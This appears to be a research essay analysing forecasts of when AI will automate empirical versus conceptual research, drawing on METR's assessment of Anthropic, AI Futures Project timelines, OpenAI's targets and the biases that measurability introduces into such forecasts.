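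Benchmarks therefore seem to overstate the length of real research tasks that agents can finish, by a factor that could be anywhere from about three to several tens. All these figures come from tasks with clear outcomes, so they show a difference between tidy and messy empirical work but not how much further behind AI is at conceptual work.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Success rates don't show how much agents speed up research as a whole. METR tried to measure that more directly for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

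METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is the models' scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that these scores grew 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

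The estimate depends on how METR analysed the scores. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Overall, METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Lewis's objection about unequal units also applies to "twice as fast".

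The scores of Anthropic's internal models fit a faster trend better than a single jump in capabilities, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the company's public models could argue that capabilities jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise improved at the old rate.

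### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and other factors probably contributed to the first speed-up in late 2025.

If AI is responsible for most of a doubling in the pace of AI progress, it must be making researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), which she wrote without seeing the unredacted assessment. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must contribute three units to double the total from two to four, so algorithmic research must go three times as fast.

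Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour *L* and experiment compute *C* matter equally, so that progress in algorithms is proportional to √(*L* × *C*). If *C* stays on its old path, labour has to grow ninefold to triple progress. Because the size of the acceleration is uncertain, she estimates a four- to ninefold increase in labour. She then raises her estimate to about tenfold, because the easiest improvements run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

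Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption about experiment compute. When a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong reason to buy more computing power for experiments. If Anthropic did so, AI's share of the acceleration would fall below 50 percent. In the example above, if experiment compute also tripled relative to its old path, labour would need to triple rather than grow ninefold.

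This disagreement matters for conceptual work because the share *s* of research that people must do themselves limits how much AI can raise output. A tenfold speed-up in labour is possible only if the work that AI doesn't speed up used to take at most a tenth of researchers' time. If choosing directions and interpreting unclear results took more than that, either AI is already speeding up some of this judgment or the tenfold figure is too high. A threefold speed-up is possible even if the work that AI doesn't speed up used to take a third of researchers' time. The public evidence makes it hard to rule out either figure.

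### What the redactions removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material.

Outside readers can therefore examine the benchmark trend but not METR's reasons for attributing most of it to AI. Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks, which Mowshowitz says found nothing that would clearly stop research from accelerating further. That analysis may be the part most relevant to the gap, since human judgment could remain a bottleneck once agents handle the experiments.

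Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the private case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. It could be, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Publishing everything would have let others test the conclusion, but might not have settled the question.

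Access to the private version of Anthropic's August report changed what METR could say about the company's claims. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

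### Which work gets into the records

Researchers choose what to delegate, so the success rate depends on their choices as well as the agents' ability. OpenAI acknowledges that its mix of tasks changed between March and October. Suppose agents succeed at 60 percent of routine two-to-four-hour tasks and 10 percent of difficult ones. If routine tasks made up 26 percent of those delegated in March and 72 percent in October, the overall rate would rise from 23 to 46 percent, the increase OpenAI observed, even if the agents had not improved.

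The bias can also make progress look smaller than it is. Suppose the agents then improve, to 80 percent on routine tasks and 30 percent on difficult ones, and researchers respond by delegating mostly difficult work. If only a tenth of the tasks are now routine, the overall rate falls from 46 to 35 percent. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks, which suggests that the published trend could understate progress. But researchers had also gained months of practice at spotting what agents do well, which could make the trend overstate it. To separate these effects, a company would have to keep running new models on a fixed sample of old tasks, or pick tasks at random from researchers' plans and have agents attempt all of them.

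Leaving out uncertain outcomes can also distort the success rate. If a third of all tasks had no clear outcome and 46 percent of the rest succeeded, the true rate could be anywhere from 31 percent, if every unclear task failed, to 64 percent, if every one succeeded. The unclear tasks are also unlikely to be a random sample. Fixing a broken program leaves a program that runs, but advising a researcher on whether an experiment tests the right thing may leave nothing that a classifier can check.

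Much conceptual work never becomes a task. A researcher might spend ten minutes asking an agent about a threat model, notice a flaw in it, and drop a project planned for the next month. The log would show a short conversation with no outcome, although that conversation may have saved more time than a week of coding. Agents also make conceptual choices inside other tasks, such as what to compare a new method with. OpenAI's classification would probably count most of the tokens spent on these choices as code or analysis.

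Planning may make up a small share of the logs because agents are bad at it, because researchers prefer to do it themselves, because managers require a person to make the decision, or simply because it takes few words. Companies could learn more by having an agent and a researcher each write down, before an experiment, whether to run it and what they expect, then comparing both answers with the result. The logs would then include outcomes for some decisions, but still not for a choice between two definitions of an aligned system.

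## Forecasts of when AI will do each kind of research

The most detailed forecasts of automated research come from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario. OpenAI has set itself target dates, and several individual researchers have published estimates. Most of these forecasts extrapolate the trends in time horizons and company records.

### From automated coder to superhuman researcher

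*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) sets out a series of milestones, three of which matter for the gap:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Main basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace an AI company's entire coding staff | METR's time horizons |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Replace the company's researchers too, with research taste equal to the best human's | Estimates of how fast research taste improves |
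| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | A conversion from ability at AI research |

The first two milestones mostly concern empirical research, since a company can test a new training method by training a model with it. Conceptual research has no milestone of its own, and only the third clearly includes it, because "virtually all cognitive tasks" covers philosophy and judging safety cases. The time between the second and third milestones is therefore the model's closest estimate of the gap between AI doing empirical research and AI doing conceptual research, though the project describes the conversion behind the third milestone as very rough.

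The project bases the first date on time horizons. It extends METR's trend and guesses how long a horizon an automated coder would need, then adjusts for slower growth in computing power and for AI speeding up research. It also allows each doubling of the horizon to take less time than the last, on the grounds that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length.

This last adjustment has a large effect. If an automated coder needs a horizon of ten working years, or about 20,000 hours, and horizons start at 27 hours and double every four months, reaching that horizon takes 9.5 doublings, or 38 months. It takes 25 months if each doubling is 10 percent shorter than the last, and 59 if each is 10 percent longer. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that the parameter controlling this in the project's own model could move the forecast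 for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model has 8 parameters instead of 33.

Nobody knows whether ten years is the right horizon, either. Cotra points out that few software tasks are inherently a year long, because a team can usually split a big project into pieces of a few weeks. If AI could do the splitting, agents with an 80-hour horizon might handle projects of any size. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months. The only inherently year-long task she suggests is a mathematician's work on a hard conjecture. Some conceptual research may be similar, because the question of what makes a system aligned is hard to divide among people who each see only part of it.

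In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for the date. They added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one, their favourite, on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. They assume that the part of uplift above 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is now *u* and that part doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it will be

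1 + (*u* − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The formula then gives 5 × log₂(19/1), or about 21 months. Changing one estimate at a time shows how much depends on them:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
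| 1.04 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

The 3.5-month figure comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, after a correction for an unusually strong model. The AI Futures Project thinks the staff probably overestimate their uplift. The surveys are also hard to compare, because the earlier figure is a median for a group selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean. The 1.04 figure is Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards.

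All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be more encouraging if different people had chosen the parameters for each method. They tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters, but accept they may have leaned towards their existing views.

### How the forecasters estimate research taste

In the AI Futures model, research taste means skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. Better taste means more progress from each experiment. The model's forecast of when AI becomes a superhuman researcher depends on how good AI's taste is when coding is automated, how fast it improves after that, and how far ahead the best human researchers are of typical ones.

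There is little data on any of these. According to the 2025 description of the model, only some of its parameters rest on evidence, and the others are intuitive guesses. In August, Lifland raised his estimate of the best researchers' advantage over the median from a factor of 3.7 to 4. He also made an increase of about a tenth in his estimate of the rate at which AI's taste improves. He made both changes because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. According to Halstead, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste on P-Zero's verifiable tasks in preliminary results.

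That evidence may not apply to taste in conceptual work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose between pairs of AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other humans. The two tests used different models and tasks, so the difference in their results could have several causes.

Intuition also explains much of the disagreement among the forecasters. On the AI Futures Project's blog, one forecaster guesses that, outside the model's explicit parameters, the biggest source of disagreement with Kokotajlo about when the automated coder will arrive is "a pure vibes-level difference". Most of their disagreement about progress after that milestone comes from how fast they expect AI's research taste to improve.

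### The November 2026 update

AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved later and then earlier. The model behind AI 2027 predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, in 2027 or 2028. The December 2025 model moved full automation of coding to about 2032, mainly because the project changed how it modelled AI's effect on research. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

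The biggest change came in November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's figures imply AI is making AI progress 1.7 times as fast. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

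They used several methods to estimate the date:

| Method | Data or assumption | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extend growth in research taste in a straight line | The recent pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extend growth in labour uplift | Staff's own reports of their uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the spread of automation across tasks | Anthropic's ratings of its research tasks | Late 2027 |
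| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | Self-reported uplift, or no meaningful automation a year earlier | December or July 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | AI software research alone can sustain ever faster progress | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match METR's estimate | METR's assessment of Anthropic | February 2027 |

None of these methods uses a measure of conceptual work. Several of the six also depend on data from inside Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

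The earliest date, February 2027, deserves particular caution because it comes from a small and unusual set of the model's runs. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the August model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up this large by November. If the model was wrong about the speed-up for a reason that also affects what happens next, those runs will be misleading. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but could not reach a strong conclusion. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

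Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts the self-reported uplift behind some of the other dates. Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold speed-up, but Tadepalli calculates that even with a 7-fold speed-up, Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to use the best AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies only about a 1.3-fold speed-up, though that figure leaves out whatever help the older GPT-5.2 already gave.

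Forecasters who agree on when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive can still disagree about the gap between that and top-expert-dominating AI. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. If the superhuman researcher arrives in 2027, this implies a good chance that the gap is less than a year. Tadepalli objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its findings are no evidence that AI would then quickly master everything else. People who expect a long gap usually dispute this step because they think outside factors, such as collecting data in other fields, would slow progress. Tadepalli finds a bottleneck at "fuzzy" tasks plausible but has not examined the question closely.

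Mowshowitz (2026) was more sympathetic to the update. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50 percent, and says he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### OpenAI's target dates

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that an "intern-level AI research assistant" was plausible by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (quoted in Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). He also called these the core thrust of OpenAI's research programme, so they were goals the company was working towards as well as forecasts.

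On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal according to its own measurements. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This covers work on questions that somebody else has specified. The definition does not include a success rate, which matters for tasks this long. In October, OpenAI's agents finished 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. If their success kept falling with task length as it did between two and eight hours, they would finish only about 17 percent of three-day tasks. That is a long extrapolation, and the definition allows for more human help than these agents had, but it suggests that a system could meet the definition without usually succeeding at tasks that take days.

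OpenAI's target for 2028 is a system that can advance both deep learning and alignment under human supervision. The eighteen months between its two targets are a forecast of how long it will take to get from an assistant to a researcher. Because OpenAI gave a single date for both fields, the targets do not show how much longer conceptual research might take than empirical research.

### Forecasts about conceptual research

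None of these forecasts gives a separate date for conceptual research or for alignment research. Some cover both only by implication, because they predict AI that can do almost everything. *METR Time Horizons*, for example, suggests a median of three years to artificial general intelligence, based on how fast horizons were growing in early 2026. The post notes that METR measures only coding tasks, on which AI companies concentrate, and checks the trend against the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had also sped up. This comparison helps show whether progress accelerated, but the index emphasizes programming and mathematics, which limits what it can show about conceptual work.

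Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* comes closer to the distinction between empirical and conceptual research, because it separates tasks by how easy they are to check. It predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50 percent horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. One working year is about 74 times METR's November figure of 27 hours. The predicted horizon at 90 percent reliability is much shorter, at hours or days. The forecast implies a large gap between kinds of software work, but it covers only software.

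In the August update, Halstead suggests that "epistemics and alignment" could become the bottleneck even for the first milestone, an automated coder. If software work needs both good judgment and narrow technical skill, and judgment improves more slowly, extra technical skill will eventually stop helping much. Partly for this reason, he lowered the model's estimate of the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 percent. His coding forecast therefore depends partly on conceptual ability, but he does not estimate when AI will have that ability.

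Researchers could survey people about conceptual research directly, but the answers might depend heavily on the wording. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, cited in the 2025 description of the AI Futures model, the median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. "Expert-level conceptual research" would be at least as hard to define.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

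Most recent forecasts of AI progress were too slow. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were also too slow, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Among the questions Todd could score were these:

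| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems with known answers | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest METR horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
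| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers, surveyed in 2024: median of about 2054 | September 2026 |

Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may be too high.

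The misses are also less independent than they look in the table. In early 2025, forecasters could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd often chose a figure halfway between the faster and slower trends. The faster trend continued, but if progress had slowed, many of the same forecasts might have been too high. The record is good evidence that forecasters gave too little weight to the recent trend, but it doesn't show that they will always underestimate progress.

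Every question in the table has an answer that somebody can count, look up or verify. The mathematics question comes closest to conceptual research. Todd gave AI only a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by December 2027, and had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. He was wrong about mathematics, where people can check a new insight by checking the proof. His mistake is a reason to be less confident in a long gap, but a forecaster who made it could still be right about philosophy.

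Lifland and Kokotajlo have graded the numerical predictions in their own AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By August, with more data, the project put it at 70 to 90 percent. Progress was much slower on one measure, how far AI speeds up AI software research, partly because the project had since lowered its estimate of that speed-up at the start of the scenario. Because the starting estimate can change, a forecast of this speed-up is hard to score even afterwards. The same may be true of coding uplift, which the project now prefers as a basis for predicting the automated coder.

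Forecasts of countable quantities can also become hard to score, as Cotra's prediction of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 shows. On 14 January, when she made it, she gave a 60 percent chance that the figure would fall between about 15 and 40 hours. By 5 March she had raised her guess to over 100 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of METR's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, so she found it implausible that agents would still struggle with 24-hour tasks ten months later.

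If the 27-hour horizon that METR reported in November keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 35 hours by the end of December. That is within Cotra's original range but far below her revised guess. Her guess was for tasks like those in METR's older set, whereas METR now uses harder tasks, and its figure covers only public models. Cotra warned in March that METR might struggle to build tasks long enough to measure horizons through the end of the year.

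Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to start saturating LMCA, their test of judging arguments, around August 2027. This is at least one forecast about conceptual reasoning that can soon be checked, but it covers only how fast models will learn to rate short critiques as experts do, which is a small part of conceptual research.

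## How measurability distorts forecasts of the gap

Forecasters have years of data on AI's progress at empirical research but very little on its progress at conceptual research. Forecasting the gap requires a date for each, so an error in either date affects the forecast.

Call the true date of expert-level empirical research *E* and the true date of expert-level conceptual research *C*. The gap is *C* − *E*. If a forecaster predicts the dates *Ê* and *Ĉ*, the forecast gap is *Ĉ* − *Ê*, and its error is

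(*Ĉ* − *Ê*) − (*C* − *E*) = (*Ĉ* − *C*) − (*Ê* − *E*).

The error in the gap is the error in the conceptual date minus the error in the empirical date, counting years too late as positive and years too early as negative. A forecaster who puts both dates a year too early still gets the gap right. One who puts the empirical date a year too early and the conceptual date a year too late makes the gap two years too long.

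Misjudging the overall speed of AI progress does not cancel out in this way. Suppose AI will reach expert level at empirical research in one year and at conceptual research in three, but a forecaster assumes half the actual speed of progress. The forecaster will then predict two years and six years, a gap of four years instead of two. Most of the recent forecasts underestimated the speed of AI progress, and anyone who repeats that mistake for both dates will overestimate the gap.

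### Why the empirical date tends to be too early

Benchmark designers need tasks that are cheap to run and score, so they mostly choose checkable empirical tasks. METR, which estimated horizons on nine benchmarks in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), expects every benchmark to be easier for AI than real tasks in the same field. This is consistent with METR's original study, in which agents did worse on messier tasks. A forecaster who treats benchmark performance as performance on real research will therefore put the empirical date too early and make the gap too long.

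The size of the error depends on how horizons on benchmarks and on real work grow. If the benchmark horizon is always *k* times the real one and both double every *d* months, the benchmark date is early by

*d* × log₂ *k* months,

however long the tasks are. If real horizons double more slowly, the error grows the further ahead the forecaster looks. In 2025 METR did not know which of these was true. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports Naam's finding that the distance between forecasts and company data had roughly tripled since June, which suggests slower growth. But that finding is for horizons at 80 percent success. At 50 percent, OpenAI's internal success rates imply a horizon that has grown almost as fast as METR's.

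Training makes the problem worse because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, is easiest to apply to tasks that a program can score. *How to game the METR plot* argues that this affects the time-horizon trend, because developers are actively trying to improve their models on the kinds of tasks METR uses.

The choice of benchmarks may add to the bias. METR suspects that researchers tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress within months, so an average over published benchmarks would leave out the slow fields. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a similar pattern in machine learning research as a whole, where benchmarks reward incremental gains in score and a different approach has to match years of accumulated tuning before anyone takes it seriously.

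### Errors in the conceptual date

Without a test of conceptual research, a forecaster has to rely on a prior, meaning whatever they believed before seeing any data, and can easily leave it unchanged as news about empirical research arrives. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a retitled version of METR's original time-horizon paper, extended the trend and estimated that AI would reach a horizon of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If a forecaster had used the middle of that range, about the end of 2029, as the date for empirical research and guessed the end of 2032 for conceptual research, the gap would have been three years. METR's latest figures bring the month-long horizon forward to about September 2027. Updating only the empirical date widens the gap to more than five years, although nobody has learned anything about conceptual research.

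A consistent forecaster would move both dates, since faster computers and better training methods probably help with both kinds of work. If the forecaster's uncertainty is roughly normal, with standard deviations σ*ᴇ* and σ*ᴄ* and a correlation of *ρ* between the two dates, then news that moves the empirical date by Δ should move the conceptual date by

*ρ* × (σ*ᴄ* / σ*ᴇ*) × Δ.

For example, suppose a forecaster is uncertain by one year about the empirical date and by three years about the conceptual one, with a correlation of only 0.3 between them. If news moves the empirical date by Δ, the conceptual date should move by 0.9Δ, so the gap should hardly change. The conceptual date moves almost as much despite the weak correlation because the forecaster is much more uncertain about it.

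News about AI research moves both dates in the AI Futures Project's model, so the model avoids the mistake of leaving the conceptual date unchanged. For example, METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest single influence on the November forecasts by Lifland and colleagues. But the forecast gap between the dates depends on the model's rough conversion from AI research to other work, which is not based on measurements of conceptual work.

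Relying on a prior also makes unmeasured progress look like no progress. Lotfi and colleagues give an example from machine translation. Researchers were trying neural networks by 1997, but statistical methods kept scoring best on benchmarks for years. Neural translation then caught up quickly once researchers had enough data, computing power and experience with training. The benchmarks alone gave little reason to expect this. Something similar has happened with conceptual reasoning. Cooper and colleagues did not publish the Conceptual Reasoning Index until August 2026, but scores on it had risen steadily since late 2024, so anyone who assumed in the meantime that models weren't improving was wrong.

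This bias usually makes the conceptual date too late, but a forecaster who starts out believing that general intelligence will soon solve everything may put it too early and have no test to correct that error.

Noise in expert ratings causes a different error. A judge who always gave the true rating would score about 85 on LMCA, the test of rating arguments, and a typical second expert would score about 72. Suppose the best model scores 68 and gains 1.5 points a month. These figures are invented, but they fit the estimate by Cooper and colleagues that LMCA will start to saturate about a year after August 2026. The date of "expert level" depends on which score the forecaster is waiting for:

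| Score taken as expert level | Months until the model reaches it |
|---|---|
| 72, a typical second expert | 2.7 |
| 85, a perfect judge | 11.3 |
| 100, exact agreement with the ratings | 21.3, by extending the line past the ceiling |

Someone who doesn't account for the noise and waits for 100 will date this milestone more than a year and a half after the model matches a second expert.

The direction of this error depends on the test's design. LMCA measures agreement with experts, so noise lowers a model's score. When reviewers grade AI and human papers without knowing which is which, noise makes the two groups look more alike. If AI papers are truly worse by 0.4 standard deviations and the grades have a reliability of 0.5, the measured difference is 0.4 × √0.5, or about 0.28. A small study might find no significant difference, and a forecaster who took that to mean the papers were equally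 good would put the conceptual date too early.

Existing tests of conceptual research cover the parts that are easiest to score and leave out finding questions and building theories. If models master the tests before they can do the rest, a forecast based on the tests will give too early a date for conceptual research and too short a gap. Lotfi and colleagues similarly argue that people have to decide through discussion what counts as aligned or safe, and that the field has not shown that better benchmark scores mean real progress on such questions.

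| Source of error | Date affected | Usual error in that date | Effect on the forecast gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks mostly contain checkable empirical tasks | Empirical | Too early | Too long |
| Developers train models on tasks they can score | Empirical | Too early | Too long |
| Forecasters rely on a prior where they have no test | Conceptual | Too late | Too long |
| Noise lowers scores for agreement with experts | Conceptual | Too late | Too long |
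| Conceptual tests cover the work that is easiest to score | Conceptual | Too early | Too short |

Four of the five distortions make the gap look too long, but they do not all apply to the same forecast. The problem of the prior affects forecasters who ignore the conceptual tests. Noise and narrow coverage affect those who rely on the tests, and push their forecasts in opposite directions. Training can also affect the conceptual date. If developers start training models to do well on LMCA, scores will probably rise faster than conceptual research ability, which would make the forecast gap too short.

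### A worked forecast

Suppose that AI counts as expert at empirical research when it has a 50 percent horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Starting from METR's 27 hours, the number of doublings needed is

log₂(167/27) ≈ 2.63,

which takes about 9.5 months at 3.6 months each. Counting from METR's November update, month-long tasks arrive in early September 2027.

If the horizon on real research is only a tenth as long, or 2.7 hours, reaching month-long tasks takes another log₂ 10, or 3.32, doublings. They then arrive about 12 months later, in September 2028. The one-tenth figure is an assumption, but it roughly fits the success rates that Udinmwen reports for agents inside OpenAI.

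A forecaster with no test of conceptual research might use a prior of September 2030 for the conceptual date. The gap is then 36 months with the benchmark horizon and 24 months with the shorter horizon, a difference of a year even though nothing about conceptual research has changed.

Another forecaster might use the expected saturation of LMCA, around August 2027, as the conceptual date. The gap then nearly vanishes, or even becomes negative:

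| Basis for the empirical date | Conceptual date from a prior (September 2030) | Conceptual date from LMCA (August 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark horizon (September 2027) | 36 months | −1 month |
| A tenth of the benchmark horizon (September 2028) | 24 months | −13 months |

A gap of −13 months means that AI masters conceptual research 13 months before empirical research. Few people would believe this, and the comparison behind it is suspect because it matches tasks of very different lengths. Experts need about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique on LMCA, while the empirical milestone is a month-long project.

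One could instead match the tasks by length. The software horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so it probably passed 15 minutes, two doublings earlier, some time in 2024. That is roughly three years before LMCA is forecast to saturate, in August 2027. This comparison is also flawed, because nearing the ceiling is a stricter standard than succeeding half the time. Still, it changes the estimated gap from about zero to about three years, using the same measurements and the same LMCA forecast. The choice of which measurable quantity to use as a proxy for expert-level research can therefore determine the size of the estimated gap.

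The result also depends on how far real research lags behind the benchmarks and how fast it catches up. The ratio of 33 in the table comes from Naam's comparison at 80 percent success, so using it with a 50 percent horizon is only a rough check.

| Benchmark horizon divided by real horizon | Doubling time of the real horizon | Months until month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 months | 9.5 |
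| 3 | 3.6 months | 15 |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 21 |
| 33 | 3.6 months | 28 |
| 10 | 5 months | 30 |

OpenAI's internal success rates imply a doubling time of roughly five months. At that rate, the month-long milestone arrives about 20 months later than the benchmarks suggest, and the year-long milestone (2,000 hours) about 25 months later. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, each milestone would arrive 12 months later than the benchmarks suggest.

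Errors in measuring the benchmark horizon matter little by comparison. ErnestScribbler calculated that if human completion times were systematically off by as much as people differ from one another, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At METR's doubling time, that shifts the empirical date by about four months. Timing more people on the same tasks would reduce this uncertainty but would not show whether the tasks resemble research.

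The required horizon matters more. The AI Futures Project reports that in the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo cut the 80 percent horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone would bring the forecast date forward by about six months. By August, Lifland and colleagues doubted whether any finite horizon would correspond to an automated coder. For empirical research, requiring a horizon of a year instead of a month would delay the forecast date by 13 months at METR's doubling time.

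### Hard to measure, and therefore hard to train

Carlsmith argues that work is easier to automate when it is easier to evaluate, so the lack of scores that hides progress in conceptual research may also slow that progress. Cooper and colleagues give this as the reason models are usually worse at tasks without empirical or mathematical checks, and Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply to work such as choosing a new research direction. On this view, a forecaster who expects AI to automate conceptual research late because nobody can measure it may be right.

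The reply is a strong reason to expect AI to lag at conceptual research, but it applies to every judgment task, including those in empirical research. Empirical researchers write code, but they also choose experiments and interpret confusing results, which developers cannot easily score either. METR points out that the date of automating a field will probably depend on the last skills that AI acquires. Suppose AI masters research coding in 2027, the judgment needed for experiments in 2029, and the judgment needed for conceptual work in 2030. A forecaster who uses coding as the proxy for empirical research will find a gap of three years, but the true gap is one year. If AI lags because judgment is hard to train, that difficulty delays both dates, and the gap depends on how much harder one kind of judgment is to train than the other.

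Experiments may make that difference large. If a model chooses a bad experiment, the experiment can eventually fail and a developer can use the result for training, although waiting for it may be slow and expensive. A bad definition of alignment may never be corrected this way. The reply therefore supports expecting some gap even after allowing for judgment in empirical work, but it doesn't establish how long the gap would be.

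Forecasts of the gap also depend on whether a lack of feedback delays progress or permanently slows it. METR's 2025 comparison has an example of each pattern, although people can score success in both fields. For agents that use a computer through its screen, time horizons were roughly 50 times shorter than in software and mathematics but doubled at a similar rate. With a doubling time of four months, a factor of 50 is a delay of about 23 months, which fits METR's estimate that these agents were about two years behind. In self-driving, the doubling time was about 20 months, compared with two to six months for software and reasoning. If conceptual research follows the first pattern, the gap could stay at a couple of years, but the second pattern would make it much longer. The self-driving result also shows that a slow trend can have causes other than a lack of scores, since people can count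 how often a car needs help.

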